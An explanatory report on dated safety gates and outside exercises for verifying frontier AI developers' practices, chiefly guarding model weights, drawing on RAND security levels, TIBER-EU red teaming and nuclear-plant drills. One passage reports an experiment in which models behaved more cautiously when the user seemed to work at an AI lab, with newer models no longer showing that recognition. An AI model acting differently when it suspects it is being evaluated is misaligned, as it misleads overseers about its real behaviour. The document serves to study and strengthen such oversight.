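# Staged gates and external exercises for verifying AI safety measures

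## What staged gates and external exercises are

A staged gate is a dated milestone that an AI developer passes only by showing that one of its safety practices works. In an external exercise, people outside the developer design, run or judge a test of such a practice. Both apply to frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest current capability. These companies keep much of their safety work confidential, some of it for good reason, and customers, governments and rival firms have few ways to check whether it works. Emergency planners and financial auditors have long faced similar problems, and researchers who write about AI borrow a good deal from auditing.

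Fire safety in an office building can illustrate the basic terms. A safety practice is something an organisation does to prevent harm, such as having wardens on each floor lead people to the stairs when the alarm sounds. A gate is a milestone with a stated pass condition, a date or trigger, and someone who decides whether the organisation has passed. The owner of the building might agree that new tenants can move in on 1 September only if a fire officer has watched the wardens empty the building in under five minutes. Without the time limit, the date or the fire officer, this would be an intention rather than a gate. A staged roadmap is an ordered series of gates, each more demanding than the last. For example, the wardens might have to empty one floor in March, the whole building in June, and the whole building with a staircase blocked in September. An evacuation is an external exercise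 if the fire brigade picks the day, sets off the alarm and times it.

A frontier developer's safety practices include blocking misuse of a model, responding to incidents and guarding the model's weights. The weights are the learned numbers that make up the model, so anyone who copies them has the model. A gate for guarding the weights might require that, by a given date, a hired team has spent a month trying to copy them and failed.

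Some exercises are discussions, while others require people to act. According to *Exercise Descriptions*, from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), a tabletop exercise is a discussion of a simulated emergency and is useful for finding weak points in a plan. In drills and larger operational exercises, staff respond to the scenario by making calls or moving people and equipment. A tabletop fire exercise can show that wardens know the plan, but not that the stairs are clear. Finding that out takes more preparation. FEMA's *Continuum of Exercises* runs from seminars to full-scale exercises, with planning and training time increasing along the way.

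The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI developers, argues that outside testing supplements a developer's own testing but cannot replace it, because staff know their systems deeply while outsiders bring independence. The Forum represents the companies being tested, but its point about staff knowledge is hard to dispute.

### Two meanings of "capability"

In writing on AI safety, "capability" usually means what a model can do. A capability threshold, more clearly called a danger threshold, is a level of model ability at which the developer must have stronger safety practices in place. OpenAI, for example, rates a model "High" in biology and chemistry if it can give meaningful help to novices trying to create known threats. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, surveyed the safety policies of twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*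 (2025) and found that nine set capability thresholds.

Emergency planners also use the word "capability" for what an organisation can do. The US Code's *Definitions* (2019) describes a capability as the ability to accomplish tasks "under specific conditions and to specific performance standards", and attributes it to people who have training, equipment and practice in exercises. A gate concerns capability in this sense, and confusing it with a model's capability leads to bad inferences. A developer whose model does poorly on a bioweapons test has learned something about the model but nothing about whether its own staff could stop someone from stealing the weights.

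An if-then rule combines the two senses. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) uses two sets of measures, one for the level of risk and one for how well the protections work. If the risk measure reaches its threshold, the protection measure must reach a threshold of its own. The first is a danger threshold, and the second could serve as a gate's pass condition. The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar sequence in which a model crosses a threshold and the developer applies protections, then evaluates whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Nobody can be sure when a model in training will cross a threshold, which is one reason to tie some gates to a trigger instead of a calendar date.

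### Frontier safety frameworks and why outsiders struggle to check them

Developers publish their danger thresholds in a frontier safety framework, a company policy on how to identify, assess and limit catastrophic risks from AI models. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own a Preparedness Framework. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Besides thresholds, a typical framework covers the security of model weights, safeguards against misuse, and the conditions under which the company would halt a release or stop training. California now requires large developers to publish a framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation.

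The promises are hard to check partly because of how companies word them. Stelling and colleagues studied the twelve frameworks and found that most developers use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for steps as large as pausing development. A company that has promised only to consider a pause can keep its word without pausing. The researchers also scored the frameworks on 65 criteria that they drew from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The best score was 34% and the median was 18%. The low scores are less telling than the wording, because the criteria are aspirational and the field is young. The study graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

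Even if a framework is clearly worded, it can be hard to tell whether the company follows it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes a gap in knowledge between the people who carry out a framework and nearly everyone else, including the company's own board and senior managers. Outsiders can notice when a company fails to publish something it promised. Stelling and colleagues cite xAI, which released its model Grok 4 without a model card (a public report on a model's properties and tests), although its framework promised to share evaluation results. But if a developer grew careless about who can access its model weights, there might be no public sign of it.

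### What an outsider can know

An outsider may have four kinds of evidence about a safety practice, from weakest to strongest: the company's statement, its documents, an inspection of its controls (the procedures and technical measures that limit a risk), and a test under realistic conditions. Protecting a model's weights is a useful example of all four.

Suppose a developer states that only thirty engineers can reach the weights. The statement gives outsiders a claim to test and a commitment to cite later, but little reason to believe it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that companies' statements benefit from inside access but are less credible than those of a party with no conflict of interest. Financial auditing has a similar rule. *AS 2201*, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's standard for auditing US companies' financial controls,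 states that questioning staff, without other tests, is not enough to conclude that a control works.

Documents reveal more. Organisation charts and board minutes show who is responsible for the model weights, though Homewood and colleagues warn that these documents may not reveal where daily practice has drifted from policy. Working records such as request tickets and approval emails are better, because a reviewer can use them to trace who granted a particular engineer's access. However, staff who expect their messages to be read may discuss sensitive matters elsewhere. The PCAOB also separates two questions that documents tend to blur: whether a control would work if competent people operated it as prescribed, and whether they do operate it that way. A good manual can provide much of the evidence needed for the first question but little for the second.

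In an inspection, the assessor goes on site, reads the live list of accounts, interviews staff and follows a request from start to finish. Homewood and colleagues value this contact because it reveals habits that nobody wrote down. Embedded assessors, outside evaluators who spend weeks or months inside a developer, would do much of their work this way. Inspections are limited partly because employees may hold back for fear of retaliation or because their pay depends on the company's success. They also don't show how well the controls would withstand someone determined to get past them.

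An external exercise tests a control under realistic conditions. For example, a hired team tries to steal the weights, or a simulated theft sets off the night shift's alarms. Brundage and colleagues point to penetration testers, specialists whom companies hire to break into their systems. These testers search for unexpected failures and combine small weaknesses, whereas a checklist only confirms that each documented requirement is in place. If the team gets in, the control has clearly failed, but a failed attempt shows only that this team, with the tools it had, did not succeed at that time. Similarly, under the PCAOB's standard, auditors generally need less evidence to conclude that a control is not working than to conclude that it is.

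Realistic tests are also harder to arrange when a model is part of what assessors are testing. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports an experiment that the nonprofit laboratory Transluce published in August 2026. The researchers kept the tasks the same but varied who the user appeared to be, and the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI laboratory. The effects were small on average. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones no longer do. An assessor testing a safeguard against misuse could therefore see better behaviour than a criminal would, and have no way to detect the difference.

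The weakest and strongest of the four are clear, but the order of the middle two is less settled. The PCAOB ranks its tests, from weakest to strongest, as inquiry, observation, inspection of documents and re-performance, in which the auditor independently carries out the control again. It thus places watching people work below reading their records, presumably because a visit lasts an afternoon and a record may cover a year. An inspection that combines both avoids the difficulty. Homewood and colleagues rank their sources from charts and minutes up to direct technical access, and they find that security risk and cost rise along with assurance, which is why nobody proposes the strongest test for every practice.

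### The case for gates and the case against

A gate makes a developer decide which practice has to work first and assign people to it before the deadline. The evidence that this improves safety is indirect, and none of it comes from gates at AI developers. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees tended to perform better when they expected an audit, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that companies expecting independent review may invest in protections earlier. The incentive is stronger if the developer has agreed to hold back some step, such as a release, until it passes the gate.

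Dates also make delay visible. Stelling and colleagues found that developers tend to commit to "developing" protections instead of specifying them in advance, which leaves no point at which the protections are late. Once a measure has a date and a pass condition, outsiders can tell when the date passes whether the developer met it, even if they don't know the reason for a failure. This seems to hold even if the developer faces no penalty.

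Shared gates could also make developers easier to compare. Stelling and colleagues combined the highest mark that any developer had earned on each criterion into one hypothetical framework. It scored 51%, almost three times the median, and each of its provisions had already been adopted by at least one company, which weakens the claim that such commitments are impractical. This comparison covers only what companies have written down, but shared gates could extend it to what they can do. Brundage and colleagues give an economic reason to want such comparisons. As long as buyers cannot observe safety, careless developers can make the same claims as careful ones while spending less.

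Critics can reply that a gate rewards whatever is easiest to measure. Brundage and colleagues, who favour outside audits, concede that auditors easily end up examining what is easiest to assess instead of what carries the most risk. They describe a company that defends its public product well but its stored model weights poorly. The company would pass a gate on the product, but a thief could steal the model and run it without the product's safeguards. A pass can mislead even when the assessors look in the right place. Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance, which means doing what the company's framework requires, from adequacy, which means that doing so is enough to control the risk, and a developer can honestly pass an undemanding gate while still being unsafe.

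Results also go out of date quickly. A developer may connect a model to a new tool or relax a filter, and Brundage and colleagues estimate that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and withdraw it once those no longer hold. A roadmap has a further difficulty because whoever writes it sets the later pass conditions long before knowing which models and attackers the developer will face.

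The remaining objection is that a developer that writes its own gates can rewrite them. Stelling and colleagues found framework revisions that weakened earlier commitments without clear justification. xAI's draft framework contained specific danger thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded those thresholds on tests of cyberattack skills, and the final framework, published that August, no longer contained them. Developers do learn things that justify a revision, but without a log of changes and reasons, an outsider cannot tell whether a revision reflects new knowledge or a weaker commitment. This objection is the most serious because better drafting and repeated tests can reduce the other two, but outsiders can hardly hold a developer to a weak gate that it may edit at will.

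How much gates can contribute to AI safety therefore depends on whether outsiders can test them given vague promises and limited access, whether the same gates can be used to compare developers that differ in size, products and models, and whether staged programmes, in AI or any other field, stay on schedule.

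## How to write a gate that an outsider can test

A testable gate has seven parts: the harm, the practice that should prevent it, an observable result, the test conditions, a judge, a date or trigger, and a consequence for failing. They are easiest to write in that order because each part narrows the choices for the next. Developers often leave out the later parts. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, found that the frameworks of five large developers sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority. Without these, an outsider can't check a result, rely on a trusted judge or know who would act on a failure.

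### The seven parts in order

A gate should define the harm as an event, so that people can agree on whether it happened. Anthropic's policy proposal, the *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), lists both unauthorised copying of a model's weights and malicious changes to them as critical safety incidents. A gate should treat these as separate harms because either can happen without the other. Theft of research ideas is a third harm. According to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, by the US research organisation RAND, a brief conversation can be enough to give an idea away, so a developer that guards its weights well may still lose its methods.

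A gate also needs to name the practice it tests. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting outdated software to bribery and armed break-in, and warned that spending on one kind of defence does not make up for a gap in another. "Protecting the weights" therefore covers too many practices for one test. Detecting and stopping a large unauthorised transfer is narrow enough, as long as other gates deal with bribery and break-ins.

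The result should be something an assessor can see or count. Among the policies METR surveyed, xAI's accepts a model for release if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and is dishonest less than half the time on a test of whether models lie under pressure. An outsider could check both thresholds, but a testable threshold isn't necessarily strict. The second would let through a model that lies in 49% of cases.

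How hard a gate is to pass depends on the test conditions. If it requires only that "an outside team fails to steal the weights", the developer can pass by hiring two beginners for a weekend. The gate should specify the team's size, experience, budget, time and starting access. RAND describes a serious test as one that uses an elite external team with substantial funding and access to the system's design and code. Publishing all these details could help real attackers, which Anthropic (2026) gives as one reason for redacting parts of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated safety goals. A developer can publish the pass condition and give the sensitive details to the judge before the test begins.

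The gate should name its judge in advance, and the judge should be someone other than the developer. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) includes a goal to build an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards that would do at least as well as the outsiders it pays to look for them. The goal had a date and a sensible comparison, but Anthropic made the comparison itself and declared success in October 2026. The company may well be right, but outsiders have only its word for it. Even *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the most heavily protected AI facilities, has the developer's own chief security officer or site security manager accredit the building.

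The last part of a gate, after the date or trigger, is the consequence. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve policies and conditions for halting development in eight. A consequence works best if the developer can carry it out immediately and outsiders would notice if it didn't, as with a postponed release. Reputational damage alone is a weaker consequence. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (2026) that Anthropic says falling short of its roadmap would "reflect poorly" on the company but does not treat the goals as hard commitments.

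### Dates, danger thresholds and steps in development

A calendar date is the easiest trigger for outsiders to watch, but models may improve sooner than the people who chose the date expected. Anthropic's roadmap, as updated on 19 October 2026, sets a target of 1 July 2027 for a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements. On the same page, the company says it is plausible that its systems could fully automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but does not name the security list among them. If models improve that fast and the security work finishes on schedule, a model that would be enormously valuable to a thief could be protected for months only by defences that the company had already decided to strengthen.

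A danger threshold avoids this by tying the practice to what the model can do. If the model can do X, practice Y must be in place. Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, sees this as a way around disputes over how fast AI will progress. People who think a dangerous ability is decades away lose little by agreeing to a rule they expect never to apply. Painter, METR's policy director, has also seen such rules lead companies to hire more security staff, because managers realise that weak security could delay the next model.

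However, a threshold only works if the developer notices when a model crosses it, and tests of ability become less useful as models improve. Painter described tasks that METR had designed to take skilled researchers eight hours. Models in early 2025 already did about as well on them as the researchers did in their first two hours. Once a model can do the hardest tasks available, the developer has no failures to cite as evidence that it is below the threshold.

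Even if a developer promptly detects that a model has crossed a threshold, that may be too late for a safety measure that takes years to build. Thiergart and colleagues point out that secure buildings and security features in AI chips have to be planned years ahead. If they aren't ready when the model crosses the threshold, the developer must stop work or break its promise. In its 2026 report on automated AI research, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, writes that in the most worrying scenarios, jumps in ability as large as the jump in cyberattack skills that came with Anthropic's Claude Mythos could arrive every week or day.

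A developer has a reason not to acknowledge crossing a threshold if doing so triggers burdensome requirements. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic replaced that policy in 2026 partly because crossing a threshold would have triggered expensive measures or even a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare it crossed. A gate with such a threshold needs an outsider to judge whether it has been crossed, as well as to judge the developer's safety practice.

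The remaining option is a step in the developer's own work, such as the start of a training run, the first use of a model by staff, or a public release. The developer decides when to take the step, so it can't arrive by surprise, and the consequence of failure is simply that the developer delays the step. The choice of step matters because some risks arise before release. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misuse before release for a model at its "High" level, but during development for one at its "Critical" level. A release gate would be too late for weight theft, since a thief can copy the weights as soon as they exist. Thiergart and colleagues expect a growing share of a frontier model's value to come from research inside the company, where the model may never reach a release gate.

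Fast progress can defeat this trigger too. A model may become far more capable than planned halfway through a run, after it has passed the gate. Staff can also improve a finished model by giving it better tools, without starting another run. If the gate applies only to runs above a certain amount of computing power, a more efficient training method may avoid it. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* acknowledges that the computing power needed to train dangerous models may fall over time. Outsiders can rarely see a training run begin, so the developer would have to notify the judge.

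The simplest remedy is to use all three triggers and let the gate fall due at whichever comes first. For practices that take a long time to build, the danger threshold should be set well below the level of real danger, to leave time for the work. A gate could also test readiness, by requiring a developer to show that it has the buildings, hardware and contracts to reach the highest security level within six months of deciding to. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to prepare the slow parts early enough to make this possible. A gate with several triggers may fall due with little notice, so a careful developer could miss it through bad luck. A delay would be a tolerable consequence in that case, but a fine would be harsh.

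### RAND's security levels

A gate on weight theft needs to specify the kind of attacker it covers. RAND's 2024 report defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attacker a system should be able to stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers to be stopped | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and skilled hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs, internal security reviews |
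| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Monitoring of copies of the weights, mandatory outside reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees | Software that makes copying harder, an elite outside attack team, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, staged attempts to steal the weights, four independent layers |
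| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

Defining levels by attacker keeps attention on whether the defences work. The accompanying lists of measures are only RAND's estimate of the minimum needed, and RAND says they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A developer that has installed every SL3 measure has good reason to expect it could stop a criminal syndicate, but still has to test this.

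Such tests become less practical at higher security levels. A developer can hire people with the skills of a criminal gang, but for SL5, Thiergart and colleagues describe an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. No private assessor could stage that, so a gate at this level would have to rely on inspections and tests of individual parts. Experts also disagree about what the upper levels require. RAND's interviewees largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but their views on the strongest states ranged from believing SL3 measures would be enough to believing no system would seriously hinder them.

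### What developers claim, and why SL5 needs government help

Developers rarely state their level in RAND's terms. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic keeps a firm commitment to its ASL-3 security measures, which are already in place. Its roadmap describes the aim as "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". SL4 now appears only among the steps Anthropic recommends for the industry. In 2025, Google DeepMind's framework also only recommended security levels, ranging from about SL2 to about SL4 depending on the model's abilities.

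No company's security level is public, so outsiders can only estimate it. The 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier developers at roughly SL3, which would not be enough against a state. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, also had to estimate.

SL5 remains a target for later. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. Williams and Freund report a similar view from Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 revision of Anthropic's policy. The task force behind the draft SL5 standard aims to make the level achievable by 2028 or 2029. Senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, though this does not commit their employers to it. The 2028 or 2029 target may still be too late. The task force designed the standard mainly for an AI company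 close to automating its research, and the draft cites OpenAI's expectation of having automated researchers by 2028.

Developers need government help partly because the people who handle the weights can be a security risk. A foreign intelligence service may recruit an employee or place an agent on staff, and companies can't vet staff as well as governments can. Thiergart and colleagues propose five tiers of background checks and monitoring, which they call the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearance. They doubt this would be enough and suggest developers may need classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements with government, or new legal powers.

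Hardware is another obstacle. Thiergart and colleagues note that commercial AI chips are not designed to resist physical attack, and that some of Nvidia's protections depend on a separate processor that an attacker might compromise. Individual developers may struggle to get chipmakers to change this. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national effort to reach SL5, and IFP recommends that US defence and intelligence agencies help write shared guidelines for protecting weights and test them in a government facility. A government could also provide attackers whose skills are close to a state's, which would make an SL5 gate easier to test.

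### An invented example: four gates against weight theft

In this example, the developer Fernhill and all dates and figures are invented. The weights of Fernhill's newest model take up two terabytes. Fernhill agrees to four gates, and the same outside security firm judges each one.

| Gate | Pass condition | Due | If missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Inventory | In ten working days, the assessor finds no copy of the weights, or way to reach one, that is missing from Fernhill's list | 1 February 2027 | Fernhill makes no new copies |
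| 2. Inspection | Two people approved each of 50 grants of access chosen by the assessor, and data cannot leave the protected servers faster than 200 megabits per second | 1 May 2027 | Only ten named people keep access |
| 3. Announced exercise | Staff detect a simulated theft and cut it off within 60 minutes | 1 August 2027, or before the next large training run if earlier | The run waits |
| 4. Unannounced exercises | Staff do the same without notice, every time | 1 December 2027, or before staff first use a model that could automate most of Fernhill's research, if earlier | The model stays out of use |

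The inventory comes first because securing the main servers doesn't protect copies stored elsewhere. RAND treats gathering all copies onto a few monitored systems as a precondition for many other controls. An assessor can't prove that the list is complete, but can make omissions likely to be found. Model weight files are large and hard to hide, so the assessor scans Fernhill's storage for them. The assessor also plants several marked dummy files before Fernhill draws up its list, and Fernhill fails if it misses one. The search for access paths has to include suppliers. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach in April 2026 in which unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access given to a contractor. They used the model rather than stealing its weights, but an inventory should reveal routes to both.

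The 60-minute limit in Gate 3 is useful only if the speed limit in Gate 2 works. At 10 gigabits per second, a thief could copy the two terabytes of weights in about 27 minutes, and a team that stopped the transfer after an hour would be too late. At 200 megabits per second, the copy would take about 22 hours, so a thief stopped after 60 minutes would have 90 gigabytes, or 4.5% of the weights. The assessor therefore tries to exceed the speed limit instead of just reading the settings. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Fernhill reduces the disruption by limiting only the servers that hold the weights.

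For Gate 3, a hired team starts with an ordinary engineer's account and tries to remove a file of random numbers the same size as the weights. Timing starts when the first data leaves the protected servers and stops when staff have blocked the transfer and disabled the account, so an alarm that nobody acts on does not count. Staff know the day of the test, so it shows whether the tools and procedures work when people are ready. A failure usually means that something basic needs repair, and repeating the test on the night shift to confirm it would add little.

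At Gate 4, the assessor no longer gives warning of the exercise. The assessor chooses nights and holidays, varies the route, and repeats the exercise as often as the desired confidence requires. Fernhill could pass by blocking every large transfer, so the assessor also sets a limit in advance on how many legitimate transfers staff may block, and counts them. A developer that passed all four gates would have good evidence that it could stop one kind of theft by an attacker at about SL3, but little evidence about whether an employee could carry a disk out of the building.

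### Rewriting two vague gates

Suppose that a developer promises to have "robust security" before it trains its next model. Nobody could show that it had broken this promise, because the wording names no attacker and no result. A testable version might read:

> The developer will undergo a four-week test by an outside team of six experienced penetration testers before it starts any training run that uses more computing power than its largest run so far, and no later than 1 March 2027. The team will start with an employee's account and the system's design documents. The developer passes if the team removes no more than 1% of a dummy file the size of the model's weights. A named security firm will choose the team and publish the result. If the developer fails, it will not start any such run until it has repaired the faults and passed a new test by a different team.

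This is narrower than "robust security", and deliberately so. A developer that also worries about sabotage should write a second gate for it.

The other vague gate promises to have "most improvements made" by a certain date, much like the "strong majority" in Anthropic's roadmap. Outsiders can't count a majority of a list they haven't seen, and a developer could finish the easy items and leave the important ones. Counting also suits security badly. Anthropic itself writes on the same page that security depends on the weakest link, and a thief needs only one of the improvements to be missing. A better version fixes the list and protects its most important items:

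> By 1 July 2027, the developer will complete at least 36 of the 40 security improvements, including all 12 marked as critical, on the list it gave to a named assessor on 1 January. An improvement counts as complete only when the assessor has tested it in use. The developer may replace an item only with the assessor's written consent. The assessor will publish the number completed and whether any critical item is outstanding. If the developer misses the target, it will release no new model until the assessor confirms that the developer has met the target.

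The list can stay confidential. Fixing it in January prevents the developer from reaching 90% in June by deleting unfinished items.

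## How to choose and run an external exercise

A gate's pass condition limits which exercises are suitable. If staff must be able to cut off a theft within an hour, the developer can pass only by having them do it in an exercise, perhaps at night. If managers only have to agree on who may shut down a model, a tabletop discussion may be enough. Realistic exercises cost more and can cause damage, so an assessor should ask for no more realism than the pass condition requires.

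### Four types of exercise

A tabletop exercise is the cheapest kind, but it tests only the plan. Staff might talk through what they would do if a journalist called to say that somebody was selling the company's model weights. Within an afternoon, they may discover that two managers each expect the other to call the police.

In a functional drill, staff carry out a single procedure for real. An assessor could tell the night shift that a thief is using a particular engineer's account, then time how long they take to disable it. This tests whether the procedure works once someone has raised the alarm, but not whether anyone would have noticed the thief.

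An adversarial test of safeguards targets the model and the filters around it. Outsiders try to get help that the developer has promised to block, such as instructions for making a weapon. The work may take skilled testers days or weeks, but they can rerun successful attacks with little effort after the developer changes the model. The test doesn't cover attackers who avoid the filters by stealing the weights.

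An intelligence-led penetration test is the most demanding kind of external exercise. Researchers work out who would be likely to attack the organisation and how, then a hired team imitates those attackers without telling the defenders. The European Central Bank (ECB) coordinates a scheme of this kind, mainly for financial firms. According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), ordinary penetration tests often examine technical faults in one system, whereas an intelligence-led test also covers the organisation's people and procedures. Because these tests are expensive, the ECB treats one every three years as normal.

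| Type | What a good result shows | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | People know the plan and agree on who decides | Hours of discussion | Whether tools work and people act as they said |
| Functional drill | One procedure works after an alarm | Hours of work, plus preparation | Whether staff would notice the problem themselves |
| Adversarial test of safeguards | These testers could not get the model to misbehave | Days or weeks of skilled work | Theft of the weights, and later changes to the model |
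| Intelligence-led penetration test | Staff noticed and stopped a realistic attack | Months of preparation, specialist firms and some risk to live systems | Stronger attackers, and methods that the rules forbid |

A sensible rule is to choose the least demanding exercise that could expose the failure the gate is meant to catch. A developer with a broken alarm could do well in a tabletop exercise on weight theft, so that exercise can't determine whether the developer passes a gate on detecting theft. It may still be worth holding the tabletop exercise first, because it can reveal simple problems, such as staff not having the night manager's phone number, before anyone puts months of work into a covert attack.

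### What AI has had so far

The best-documented exercise involving a frontier developer took place in June 2024. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, described it as the federal government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. More than 50 experts met for four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia and worked through a simulated cyber incident in a system that used AI. OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon Web Services took part, along with the FBI and the National Security Agency. They rehearsed how they would share information and coordinate a response. CISA used the exercise to help write a guide to handling such incidents.

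The exercise had modest benefits. A CISA official said in Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) that the agency had learned whom to contact at the companies, and the companies whom to contact in government. Knowing this can save hours in an emergency. But CISA named at least 18 participating organisations, so the four-hour exercise left little time for any one company's plans. It did not test whether OpenAI's staff would detect an intrusion or could stop one.

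Developers also hold their own exercises. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* relayed an Axios report that Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers were privately working through scenarios in which an AI system damages banks, telecommunications or power and water supplies. Some of the planning concerned how to educate Congress after such an event. OpenAI told Axios that its teams "discuss and work through" a range of scenarios, which sounds like tabletop exercises. These may well have improved the companies' plans, but without an outside judge or published results, they give other people little reason for confidence.

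RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports on a different kind of exercise, one that did not examine a developer. In seven two-hour games held between June 2025 and April 2026, former federal officials, academics, law students and RAND researchers played the US president's senior national security advisers. In the scenario, China exploits American anger about job losses and AI safety, then physically attacks AI infrastructure. The players struggled to establish who was responsible in time to respond, and wanted the government to form partnerships with developers before a crisis. The games are useful evidence of how hard the government's decisions would be, although most of the officials who would face those decisions presumably did not take part.

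All of these exercises rehearsed decisions, and none tested a developer's safety practice. CISA's came closest, because a frontier developer took part alongside the agencies it would have to call. An exercise for a gate on weight theft would have to go much further, and banks have a well-developed model for that kind of test.

### How a TIBER-EU test works

TIBER-EU stands for Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming. A red team is a group hired to attack an organisation to test it. National and European authorities run the tests under the ECB's common framework, and the UK has a similar scheme, CBEST. Regulation Tomorrow reports that an EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, requires such tests at least every three years, and that the ECB has adopted TIBER-EU for the significant banks it supervises.

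A small control team inside the bank manages the test and keeps it secret from the security staff. An outside firm gathers intelligence, and a red team, usually also from outside, carries out the attack. A test manager from the authority follows the whole process and must approve its main steps.

**Scoping.** The authority first sends written notice to a single contact at the bank. The bank must submit a project plan and choose a code name for the test within three months, and finish preparing within six. It lists its critical functions, such as making payments, and the systems behind each, including those run by suppliers. The ECB considers ten functions a reasonable maximum. For each system, the bank also sets "flags", targets that the red team tries to capture to prove how far it got. A large bank must explain in writing why it wants to leave out any critical function, and the test manager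 must approve the final selection. These rules make it harder for a bank to limit the test to its best-defended systems.

A frontier developer could scope a test in the same way. The developer's critical functions would include storing model weights, training new models and blocking misuse. A flag could be a dummy file the size of the weights, like the one in the Fernhill example. The developer would also need someone to do the test manager's job, because if it could choose its own scope without approval, it could leave out the contractor with poorly controlled access.

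**Threat intelligence.** The intelligence firm studies which groups might attack this bank, what methods they use and what they could learn about it. It may collect public information about employees or search for leaked passwords. The red team builds its scenarios from these findings. Otherwise, it would tend to use the methods it knew best. For an AI developer, the firm might find that a foreign intelligence service would rather recruit an engineer than break through a firewall.

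In a **covert test**, the red team attacks the systems that the bank uses every day, while the security staff believe that any attack they see is real. The staff therefore have to notice the intrusion themselves, which a functional drill doesn't require. The control team includes people near the top of the incident reporting chain. If the staff catch the red team, these people can intervene before anyone calls the police or warns other banks. They can also halt the test at any time.

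**Joint replay.** Once the attack is over, the attackers and defenders each write a report and go through the events together. They then share what they know about the attack and the defence, which the ECB's *TIBER-EU* (2025) guidance calls purple teaming. They might find that an alarm went off on the second night and an analyst dismissed it as a fault. From the attackers' report alone, the bank would learn only that they got through, and it might buy a new alarm instead of training the analyst.

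**Repair plan.** The bank then writes a plan to fix the weaknesses. It must include a deadline for this plan in the documents it submits at the start, before anyone knows the results. This rule is worth copying because a company that has just received an embarrassing report has reason to ask for more time.

**Attestation.** Finally, the test manager signs a statement that the test met the framework's requirements. Authorities in other countries can rely on it, so a bank with branches across Europe doesn't need a separate test in each country. The statement certifies how the parties ran the test, so a bank can receive one even if the red team captured every flag.

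The ECB deliberately gives no pass or fail. It wants the parties to trust each other, and a bank is more likely to expose its weak systems if nobody will punish it for them. A gate needs a pass condition, so an AI developer would have to adapt the scheme. The developer could first take a full test with no pass mark and repair what it finds. A new red team would then run a shorter test to decide whether the developer passes the gate. A developer might still hide weaknesses in the first test, but the second team might then find them when the result counts.

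### How much notice to give

TIBER-EU takes extensive precautions to keep its tests secret because people prepare for tests they know about. The best figures on this come from nuclear power plants. In 1991, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began staging mock terrorist attacks on commercial plants to test whether their guards could protect the reactors. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the reports on all 80 evaluations conducted up to September 2001. Each included at least one mock attack.

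The NRC gave plants up to 12 months' notice because each plant needed a second team of guards to protect it while the first took part in the exercise. Many plants also used the time to put up fences, build defensive positions or train the guards for the exercise. An NRC official quoted in GAO's *Oversight of Security at Commercial Nuclear Power Plants Needs to Be Strengthened* (2003) said that plants used more guards than their security plans called for in 52 of the first 55 evaluations, and that these plants used 80% more on average.

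Even with this help, the guards failed to defeat the attackers in at least one mock attack in 29 of the 80 evaluations, or 36%. The difference between prepared and unprepared plants was large:

| Defences during the evaluation, according to the reports | Evaluations | Guards failed at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger than the security plan required | 45 | 10 (22%) |
| As in the security plan | 35 | 19 (54%) |
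| All | 80 | 29 (36%) |

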